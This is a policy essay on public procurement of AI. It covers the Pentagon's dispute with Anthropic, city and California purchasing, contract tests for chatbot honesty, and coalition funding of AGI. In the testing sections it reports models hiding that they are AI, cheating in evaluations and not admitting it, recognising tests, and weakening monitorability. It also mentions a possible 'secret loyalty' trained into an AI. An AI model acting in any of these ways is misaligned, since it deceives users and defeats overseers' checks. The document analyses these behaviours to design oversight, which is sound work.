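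On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

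### The military's case

An army that plans around a model needs to know that the model will work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility. But an exception that requires a phone call is not much use when a swarm of drones is 40 seconds from a base.

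The other part of the case is that voters choose the president and Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, while nobody elects Anthropic's executives. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

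These are good reasons to choose another supplier but weaker reasons to label Anthropic a security risk, because Amodei had offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to a competitor. The government told Lin that only the designation would keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. She answered that Michael's memo hadn't given this reason and that ordinary purchasing rules seemed to offer other ways to exclude Claude.

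A narrower measure was also possible. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model without the government's approval if troops depend on it. Such a rule directly addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown. It wouldn't help with refusals the developer had trained into the model before delivery, and it could delay a safety fix if officials were slow to approve it.

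### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It opposed autonomous weapons because its own training and testing suggested that Claude could not yet operate them reliably, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. This reason could stop applying as models improve. The Pentagon might reply that it can test weapons for itself and decide how much risk to accept. Anthropic does know more about where its model fails, which is a reason to listen to it, though not necessarily to give it the final decision.

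Amodei wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A team of analysts might read the public posts of a few hundred people and note their politics, religion and friends, while a model could do this for millions. If the law permits each search, a contract that allows any lawful use also permits compiling the results into a database. This argument against mass surveillance applies even if Claude makes no mistakes, although Anthropic also worried that the model might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

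Defenders of the Pentagon can reasonably say that Congress should close this gap. Until then, Anthropic's position is easier to defend as a refusal to sell for these purposes than as a right to decide, after the sale, what each operation may involve. Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. The disagreement over the December meeting matters because it concerns this point.

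### Can a contract do the work of a law?

Tillipman thinks the government is using contracts to settle questions about surveillance and lethal force that belong to Congress and the courts, and that people overlook this deeper problem when they argue over whether the Pentagon or Silicon Valley should control military AI.

The type of contract makes this worse. An ordinary federal contract comes with standard clauses and a legal process for disputes. The Pentagon's deals with AI companies seem to be mostly other transaction agreements, which the Contract Disputes Act doesn't cover, so a company has only the remedies it negotiated. If a model reaches soldiers through another contractor's product, as Claude did through Palantir's, some of the important terms may be in a private contract between the AI company and that contractor.

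Remedies also tend to come after the surveillance or the strike, and in wartime a supplier may not be able to end the agreement. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used its legal powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

She also objects that the public can't read these agreements. OpenAI didn't say what type of contract it had signed, and without the full text, outsiders can't tell how its limits work or who may change them. In practice, enforcement depends on the supplier's technical controls, which Hegseth appears to treat in his memo as another obstacle to lawful use.

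Anke Allenhöfer's case for using military procurement as an interim measure is a partial reply. Congress may take years to write rules for autonomous weapons, while OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement within three days. Employees and journalists can hold the parties to even a weak clause. A supporter of OpenAI's approach could add that a contract that refers to existing law respects democratic decisions better than one containing a company's own rules. Tillipman herself points out that the Constitution and the surveillance statutes bind the government regardless of a contract's terms.

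This is a good argument for writing limits into contracts now, but it doesn't address her point about durability. The amendment came so quickly because of a public outcry, and the parties could presumably reverse it just as quickly. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so a European developer that objected to a military use would also have to rely on its contract.

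### How much leverage did each side have?

Anthropic's bargaining power lasted only as long as the military depended on Claude. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Replacing Claude had taken about seven months. If several companies make capable models, a supplier can hold out for its limits only until the buyer has installed another company's model.

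The Pentagon's power went far beyond its own spending. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the full value of the July agreement. Nobody could test this estimate because Lin suspended most of the measures. Much of the threat came through other companies, which might have had to choose between Claude and their military contracts. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

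The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note by the law firm Wiley, government lawyers also told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But those assurances concerned the designation that she struck down. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the appeals court upheld the other designation, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, which may go further than the law requires.

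Anthropic kept both limits despite this pressure. The Pentagon could replace the product but couldn't make Anthropic change its terms. A government that wanted a developer to add a limit might meet the same resistance, particularly if the limit would cost the developer more in private sales than the government could make it lose.

### Fewer suppliers, but not fewer teams

Excluding Anthropic reduced the number of companies selling AI to the Pentagon but did not remove Anthropic from the race to develop frontier AI. The company announced a new model, Mythos, on 7 April, five weeks after the designation, and news outlets soon reported that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it.

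The exclusion also rewarded companies for having fewer limits. Altman told OpenAI's staff to expect at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." In the 2019 model of a long AI race, buyers make the race safer when they turn away careless developers. The Pentagon turned away a developer that it considered too restrictive, which could push the others toward being less safe.

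If "any person" who builds unwanted restrictions into a product can be a supply chain risk, another government might try to apply the label to a developer whose model hides what it is doing or helps hackers. It would still have to show a danger to national security. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, complains that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. That uncertainty would also be a problem for a safety-minded buyer, because a company can't design for a standard that it learns about only when the government excludes it.

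### What the lawsuits made public

Most details of the dispute became public because Anthropic sued. The government filed its whole administrative record on the California court's public docket, including Michael's memo and months of emails with Amodei. Before the lawsuit, even Anthropic had not seen the documents behind its designation. OpenAI had no such dispute with the Pentagon, and the public learned about its terms from the extracts it chose to publish and from Altman's posts on X.

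## State and city contracts, and what one enforceable limit would take

American states and cities buy AI for policing, health care, schools and office work, but their contracts rarely include much about how it should behave. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari sorted the provisions of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah by subject. They classed 77% as boilerplate, standard wording used in contracts of every kind. Another 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

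These figures are shares of provisions, so a contract with 40 clauses, including one excellent clause on transparency, would score only 2.5%. They show how little of the text concerns the risks of AI, but not how many contracts leave those risks out. Kim and Kesari also describe their sample loosely, as "thousands" of contracts in one place and "over 1000" in another. Still, an omission can last ten years or more, because some of the contracts run that long.

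### Purchases that nobody reviews

Interviews with city employees help explain why the contracts look like this. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, researchers spoke to 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They found the cities through personal contacts, and large cities are overrepresented. They didn't interview suppliers, so the complaints about suppliers come only from city employees.

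These cities acquired most of their AI without a formal competition. Employees could often use a purchasing card for anything below a certain price, sign up for a free service, accept a donation, or join a contract that another government had already negotiated. Each of these routes can skip the stage where a city would add its own terms. Cities set price limits so officials can focus on the riskiest purchases, but an AI tool's price is a poor guide to its risk. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information.

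Officials who did review a purchase often didn't know what to ask. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk that it would make things up. A privacy specialist said her department asked suppliers for performance figures and then couldn't tell whether the figures were good. Officials also had difficulty comparing suppliers, because each company tested its product on its own private data.

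Many suppliers refused to cooperate, citing intellectual property when cities asked about training data. Some wouldn't give accuracy figures for different demographic groups or let a city opt out of new AI features. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI note-taker. Officials found it much harder to remove AI from software that the whole office depended on.

Cities had weak bargaining power partly because of how they ran their own purchasing. In one city that required an AI review before any purchase, an IT director dropped a deal when the supplier said basic performance data was proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards.

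Three of the seven cities had changed their purchasing process for AI. Many employees borrowed wording from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. The coalition's template requires suppliers to fix incidents and give the city a way to monitor and audit the system, but it can't help when a city buys AI without negotiating the terms.

### California as a customer

A large state should have more bargaining power than a city. On 30 March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which gave two departments until 28 July to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Companies would explain their policies and safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The state would learn what a supplier has promised to do, but certification would not necessarily involve testing the model.

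The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order "legally modest" in *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), a note by another law firm, Akin Gump, points out that the order doesn't require agencies to re-examine existing contracts. By contrast, Bloomberg Government's opinion article *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argues that AI suppliers can't afford to lose California's business. That may be true of companies that specialise in government software, but it is less plausible for a frontier developer with customers all over the world.

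The order also responds to federal actions like the Pentagon's against Anthropic. California's chief information security officer must review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, the state will issue guidance so that its agencies can easily keep buying from that company. California can therefore reduce the effect of a federal boycott, although it can't restore a company's military sales.

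### When a buyer becomes a regulator

American law gives a state more freedom when it buys and sells than when it regulates. The Constitution restricts state rules that interfere with trade between states, but the Supreme Court exempts a state acting as a market participant. In 1980, for example, the court let South Dakota's state-owned cement plant serve local customers first during a shortage.

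The exemption has limits. Four justices concluded in 1984 that Alaska couldn't require buyers of its timber to process the logs in Alaska, because the state was trying to control what they did after the sale. Federal law can also override a purchasing rule. In 1986 the court struck down Wisconsin's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because Wisconsin was punishing them for conduct that Congress had left to federal authorities. But in 1993 it let a Massachusetts agency require contractors cleaning up Boston Harbor to follow a labour agreement, because the agency was trying to finish one project efficiently, as a private owner might.

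California could probably require a chatbot on its own benefits website to disclose that it is an AI. It would come closer to regulating if it refused to buy from any company whose chatbots elsewhere didn't disclose this. European buyers face a similar restriction, because their conditions must relate to the subject of the contract.

One provision of Newsom's order comes close to this line. It asks officials how the state could avoid contracts with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. As under Wisconsin's rule, a company could lose state work over conduct that had nothing to do with the state. But a challenger would have a weaker case than in 1986, because Congress has passed no AI law as comprehensive as its labour law.

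California is also regulating AI directly. In November 2026 its officials proposed mandatory safety standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). One new law could also help public buyers by setting up a system to certify independent organisations that check AI models for safety risks. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires officials to publish the criteria for those organisations by May 2027.

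### Turning a principle into a test

Suppose a city is buying a chatbot built on a frontier model to answer questions about housing benefits. Officials want the contract to say that the chatbot "must disclose to the user that it is an AI and must not conceal errors". A supplier could sign this and later dispute the meaning of almost every word.

The simplest way to disclose that a chatbot is an AI is a banner above the chat window. The city should have one, but it won't help somebody who calls. So the contract might also state that if a user asks whether they are talking to a person, the chatbot must say in its next reply that it is an AI, whatever other instructions it has received.

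A test for this already exists. Researchers at Britain's AISI asked 784 people to imagine a conversation and find out whether the other party was human. They built *RealityTest* (2026) from the 3,152 questions these people wrote or spoke in five languages. Only 31% asked directly. Others asked something like "Are you married?" or suggested a video call, and many didn't really probe. The city would have to decide which of these should trigger disclosure. The researchers compared models only on the direct questions, where the right answer is clearest.

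The researchers gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and no instruction about disclosure. The 17 text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. When the researchers added one sentence telling the best performers never to say they were AI, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* found that eight leading models also hid that they were AI when instructed to. Seven claimed to be human even without that instruction if the task rewarded it. The contract therefore has to cover the instructions that the supplier gives the model, or the test has to include instructions that discourage disclosure.

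Concealed errors are harder to test for, because testers need to know that an error has occurred. They can cause one deliberately, for instance by disconnecting the benefits database and then asking the chatbot how much a family of four is entitled to. The chatbot passes if it reports that it couldn't look up the amount and fails if it makes one up. A workable clause might require the chatbot to tell the user whenever its records show that a step has failed. Mistakes that don't appear in the records would need a separate accuracy requirement.

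Testers should compare the chatbot's message with the records instead of asking it whether anything went wrong. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes broke the rules of a hacking exercise to reach its goal. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit this, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some seemed to misunderstand the rules, so some false reports may not have been lies.

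### How many conversations are enough?

A perfect score in a small test is weak evidence. If the chatbot's true failure rate is p, and testers hold n independent conversations, the chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, they find the failure rate at which that chance is only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than this, a perfect score would happen less than one time in 20. The same reasoning works when there are some failures, but the formula is longer.

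| Test conversations | Failures | Pass rate | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.5% | 1.05% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.10% |
| 7,750 | 3 | 99.96% | 0.10% |

If 20,000 users a year ask the chatbot whether it is human, and it fails 1% of the time, it would mislead 200 of them. The city might decide it can tolerate 20, which would mean limiting the failure rate to 0.1%.

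The city could then require a perfect score in 3,000 conversations, but a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. Allowing up to three failures in 7,750 conversations would give the city the same assurance and raise that chatbot's chance of passing to 46%. The larger test would cost more but be fairer to a supplier with a good product.

All of this assumes the conversations are independent and resemble the ones residents will have. Suppose the testers write 30 questions and ask each one 100 times. In the extreme case where the wording alone decides the answer, they have only 30 independent tests, and the highest plausible failure rate is 9.5%. This is a practical worry because in *RealityTest*, question wording explained more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model did. The city therefore needs thousands of different questions,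 preferably from its own residents.

It also needs a reliable way to mark the answers. *RealityTest* used another AI model, whose marks closely matched those of human markers on a sample of 305 replies. But if an automatic marker wrongly failed 1% of good answers, it would report about 30 false failures in 3,000 conversations. People would have to check every reported failure, and a sample of the passes to look for failures the marker had missed.

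None of the models in *RealityTest* came close to 99.9%, though newer ones may do better. A supplier that wanted the contract could retrain the model, but it would be far cheaper to add a filter that recognises the question and inserts a fixed answer. The filter would inform the city's residents just as well, but the underlying model would not change, so other customers would gain nothing from the city's contract.

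### Testers, updates and remedies

In the cities where the researchers held interviews, officials had to sign a contract before they could use a supplier's system. Our invented city should therefore make the acceptance test a condition of payment, not of signing. It should choose the tester itself, since many cities lack the staff to run such a test and a supplier's own tester has a reason to be lenient. The tester needs access to the exact system that residents will use and its records, and permission to report bad results.

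Passing once is not enough, because the supplier will update the model. In *RealityTest*, OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI in 13% of cases and the later GPT-5.1 did so in 86%, but another update could easily lower the rate. The contract could require the supplier to keep the old version running until the new one passes. A frontier developer might not do this for one city, which would then have to accept an untested model or switch the chatbot off.

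Repeated testing also gives a bad product more chances to pass by luck. A version with a failure rate right at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. If a supplier submitted ten such versions, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. The city could reduce this risk by running a larger test or combining results from several versions. It would also have to finish each test before the next update, whereas the Pentagon's evaluations of secure operating systems took years.

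If a version fails, the contract might give the supplier ten days to fix it or restore the previous one. After that, the city could stop paying, and after a month it could end the contract and recover the cost of moving to another supplier. These remedies would help much less if the city has let its telephone staff go and has no other way to answer residents.

### What the contract leaves out

Even careful officials can't foresee everything that might matter. Several of the interviewed city employees didn't regret how they had negotiated a contract until the system had caused harm. The economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analysed this problem in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), with private prisons as their main example.

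In their model, a contractor's effort e to cut costs saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e) in ways the contract doesn't cover. The best level of effort for society is where one more dollar of effort saves one dollar after subtracting the lost quality, or c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. The contractor keeps the savings and doesn't bear the loss of quality, so it continues until c′(e) = 1. It also invests too little in improving quality, because it must renegotiate with the government to be paid for an improvement and gets only half the gain.

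Suppose our chatbot checks each draft answer against the benefit rules, which costs the supplier $200,000 a year in computing. Without the check, mistakes would cost residents $300,000. If the contract doesn't mention the check, the supplier saves money by removing it. Removing it would even help the supplier meet the clause on concealed errors, because the chatbot would detect fewer errors that it had to admit.

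Hart and his co-authors conclude that a government should consider doing the work itself when cost-cutting could do serious harm that a contract can't prevent. Few cities could train a frontier model, and five of the seven in the interview study couldn't develop any AI of their own. A city with enough skilled staff could run an open-weight model on its own servers, which would at least give it control over updates and checks. Other cities could try to cover more in the contract, for example by requiring the supplier to report any change to the safeguards and letting the city reopen the terms when a new kind of harm appears.

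### Passing the test without keeping the promise

A supplier that knows how the city will test the chatbot can prepare for the test. AISI has published the written questions from *RealityTest*, so a developer could train a model on them. The model could then score well on those questions without answering new ones honestly. The city could publish the type of question but keep the questions themselves secret and replace them after each test.

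A badly chosen measure can also reward useless behaviour. A chatbot that ended every message with "I am an AI and this may be wrong" would never fail to disclose, and it might seem to admit every error, but residents would soon ignore the warning. Testers should therefore include some conversations in which nothing has gone wrong, and penalise the chatbot if it reports an error in them.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, a problem covered in AISI's December 2026 report. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. But if a model did behave better in tests than in use, the calculation in the last table would describe only its behaviour in tests.

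A chatbot that recognises tests could appear much more reliable than it is. If it hid an error in 2% of normal conversations, but recognised 90% of test conversations and behaved perfectly in those, testers would see a failure rate of 0.2%. Running more test conversations would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2%.

How much the city should worry that a test looks artificial depends on the requirement. A resident's question about whether the chatbot is human looks much the same in a test as in real life, particularly if testers copy real conversations. A planted database failure may look more artificial, though testers could reduce the difference by replaying real failures from the city's records.

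### Watching real conversations

The best way to check a model that recognises tests is to examine its ordinary work. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A contract can provide for all three. The city would run its acceptance test, check a random sample of live conversations each month, and require the supplier to keep records long enough to investigate complaints.

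Monitoring works well for disclosure, since both the question and the answer are in the transcript. It is less reliable for concealed errors, because a reviewer may not know that the chatbot quoted the wrong amount, and the records may not show why it did. Reading conversations about people's rent and income also invades their privacy, so the city would have to remove names and restrict who sees the transcripts.

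AISI's latest findings are a reason for caution about more complex systems, such as an agent that approves benefit claims by itself. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the December report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In the cheating study, models often didn't mention in their reasoning that they were about to break a rule. AISI acknowledges in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring methods are poorly understood. A clause that depends on reading the model's reasoning may therefore become less useful during a long contract.

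Audit rights let the city investigate when monitoring turns up something odd. Both the GovAI template and the EU's model clauses include them. They are useful only if the auditor can see the records and the instructions given to the model, which a supplier might call proprietary. The city can settle the question of access more easily before signing than during a dispute.

The city can also tie payment to performance. If the chatbot costs $50,000 a month, the city could hold back $10,000 until the monthly sample passes. A supplier that ignored the requirement would lose up to $120,000 a year without the city having to end the contract or go to court. The city must choose the sample, because the supplier would have a reason to choose easy conversations. Withholding payment would make Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's problem worse in one respect, because it would encourage the supplier to concentrate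 on whatever the city measures.

A payment of that size wouldn't persuade a frontier developer to retrain a model, and if the city asked for too much, it might get no contract. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic demands about transparency and accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

Cities could ask for more if they bought together. Fifty cities with our city's contract would have $6 million a year at stake instead of $120,000. They could also share a set of secret questions and the cost of marking the answers. Kim and Kesari warn that shared contracts can lock many places into the same bad terms, but a tested disclosure clause would spread just as easily.

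## A government or coalition as the main buyer of AGI

Fifty cities buying together would still choose among products that private companies had already designed. In the most ambitious version of Naudé and Dimitri's proposal, public money instead pays to develop AGI itself, and fewer teams remain. Nobody has tried this, but people have suggested doing it through a national project, a laboratory shared by several countries, or a company that governments own together.

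### A national project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes the clearest call for a national project. The commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI its top recommendation. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority under American defence supply rules. A chipmaker with a DX order for 100,000 chips would have to fill it before serving its ordinary customers.

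In the original Manhattan Project, the government owned the bomb and had no private competitors. Under the commission's plan, existing companies, apparently several of them, would do the work, and the recommendation does not specify who would own the result. Neither of the actions it lists sets a safety condition. The plan would therefore use public money to speed up the race, with no assurance of fewer teams or better limits. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies like this one are misdirecting AI policy.

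President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, but the programme's aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The White House order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Energy Department to build a platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI agents, for researchers to use on problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The order sets no goal of building AGI and puts no limits on private laboratories.

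According to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026), federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission by July 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year.

Eleven AI companies have also pledged the government $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). That is about eight times the $293 million in one federal funding call for research teams, although the credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value. Large teams applying to that call had to include a private partner. The pledges give the government cheap access to good models, but it is in a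 weak position to demand changes to a model it uses for free.

### A shared laboratory

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want several countries to share a laboratory, as European governments have done in particle physics since 1954. CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to national income. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. CERN has no commercial rivals to restrain, because companies don't profit from discovering particles.

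Seven European countries launched something similar for AI on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a French government press release, describes the European Future AI Initiative as an open, non-profit laboratory that will research AI beyond large language models. It starts with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chip company AMD, have committed €800 million of seed money over five years, and governments plan to contribute 100 million hours a year of computing time on GPUs, the chips that train most AI models.

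That allowance equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so the laboratory could complete about three such training runs a year if its chips were similar. That is a lot of computing power for an academic group, but not much for a team trying to overtake the leading developers.

The laboratory should do well on transparency, because it plans to practise open science. It won't reduce the number of teams, because it is itself a new team and is partly meant to create start-ups. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations. At the same Paris conference, President Macron said that Europe had no choice but to accelerate and could "win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back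 projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

### A company that governments own together

The third design is modeled on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global satellite communications network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how it worked. Members invested capital and received satellite service, a return on their money, and free access to inventions and technical data. An American company called COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies through competitive contracts to develop the technology.

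The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and contracts, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them.

Intelsat is also an example of governments changing a design early. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, was working on satellites in medium orbits that would mainly serve wealthy countries. Intelsat instead used geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and need simpler ground stations. The US government wanted this design partly so that the network would reach developing countries. But a coalition buying AGI would have to define good behaviour and test for it, whereas the US government knew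 which orbit it wanted and anyone could check a satellite's position.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) draws on this history to propose a detailed plan called Intelsat for AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.

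The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, and companies and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as what values to train into the model and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

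The second condition matters because the United States could reach two-thirds of the vote alone. Companies could own equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and nobody else received those votes, the American share of the remaining votes would be 52/77, or 67.5%. The United States would still need five of the other eight founders to agree, and that would be the allies' main protection.

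| | US commission's national project | Genesis Mission | European Future AI Initiative | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | US government | US agencies, with donated tools and credits | Mostly private cash, with public computing | Member governments and other investors |
| Who builds | Leading companies | National laboratories, universities and companies | A new non-profit laboratory | One or more hired companies |
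| Who owns the result | Not specified | Varies under policies the Energy Department sets | Open science, with details to settle | The project, whose members hold equity |
| What happens to rivals | They may lose priority for chips | They carry on | They carry on | Members ban their frontier training |

Only Intelsat for AGI includes all three parts of Naudé and Dimitri's original idea, since it would set limits on the design, reduce the number of teams and give several governments access to the work. It is also by far the hardest to bring about.

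### How much would a coalition have to buy?

A developer will refuse a condition if it would lose more in private business than it would gain from the public contract. Let R be its private sales without the condition and G the sales it would make to the coalition. Suppose the condition would drive away a share ℓ of its private sales, and all sales are equally profitable. The developer gains by accepting only if G is greater than ℓR. The coalition's share of the developer's potential sales, G/(G + R), must therefore be greater than ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

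| Private sales the condition would cost | Share of demand the coalition needs | Purchases needed if private sales are $30 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | $0.3 billion |
| 10% | 9% | $3 billion |
| 25% | 20% | $7.5 billion |
| 50% | 33% | $15 billion |
| 100% | 50% | $30 billion |

Private sales of $30 billion are a realistic figure for a developer, and perhaps a low one. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of nearly $30 billion, and both have grown since. The federal AI contracts that Denford, Dawson and Desouza counted came to about $2.9 billion a year, spread over many kinds of supplier. If the US government gave all of that to one developer with $30 billion of private sales, the money would roughly cover a condition that cost the developer 10% of those sales. Imposing the same condition on five developers of that size would take $15 billion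 a year.

If every wealthy government joined the coalition and together they bought 12.7% of the world's AI, matching procurement's share of their GDP, they could make it worthwhile for developers to accept a condition costing up to about 15% of private sales. That would cover audits, logs, filters and probably a good deal of safety testing, but not a ban on a popular product or a long delay to the next model.

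Above these thresholds, accepting the condition is more profitable than refusing it, but a supplier could still refuse. A company whose revenue doubles every year makes up the loss of a tenth of its sales in eight weeks and the loss of a third in seven months. If it is short of computing power, it may sell the freed capacity to somebody else. The coalition might need to account for a third to a half of demand before refusal threatened a healthy developer's business, and even then the developer might refuse on principle, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. The coalition would be in a stronger position if it could buy from a rival that accepted the condition, because the developer would then also lose sales to a competitor.

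The table greatly understates the price of a condition that stops a company from racing, because the company would be giving up its chance at AGI, which its investors may value far above this year's sales.

Governments could also get leverage by paying for computing power. In July 2026, the EU opened a call for seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). They should cost about €30 billion (roughly $35 billion), with private investors paying much of it. In early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend around $650 billion that year, largely on data centres, so the gigafactories would cost less than three weeks of that spending.

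A bigger European effort would narrow the gap. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, sets a target for Europe of 15% of global AI computing capacity by 2030 (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*). Even if Europe reached the target, private companies would presumably own much of that capacity, and a government can attach conditions as a customer only to the part it pays for.

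Paying for the whole development would give a coalition much more control, because the builder would have no private customers to please. But on current trends, the largest training run would cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, according to Forethought's 2026 plan. The United States would pay $520 billion and the other eight founders $150 billion. Split equally, that is nearly $19 billion for each of the eight, or roughly 7% of New Zealand's annual output.

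### One project or several?

Even if a coalition could afford to be the main buyer of AGI, it is unclear whether a single project would be safer than several. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this question at length and concludes that nobody should be very confident either way.

The obvious advantage is less racing between Western companies, which the Oxford model gives reason to hope for. Forethought thinks this effect might be modest. Teams inside one project can still compete, and governments could instead slow several projects through regulation. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

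By pooling computing power, a single project might increase the American lead over China, which would give its leaders time to slow down once the systems became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, and American leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause. The effect on security is also uncertain. One project has fewer systems to defend and can draw on government protection, but it is a much more attractive target for spies.

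Forethought's biggest worry is concentrated power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to notice misconduct, and less reason to sell its best systems to the public. An insider could more easily train a "secret loyalty" into the AI, so that it served one person or faction while appearing to serve everyone. Forethought's best guess in 2024 was therefore that centralisation would probably do more harm than good.

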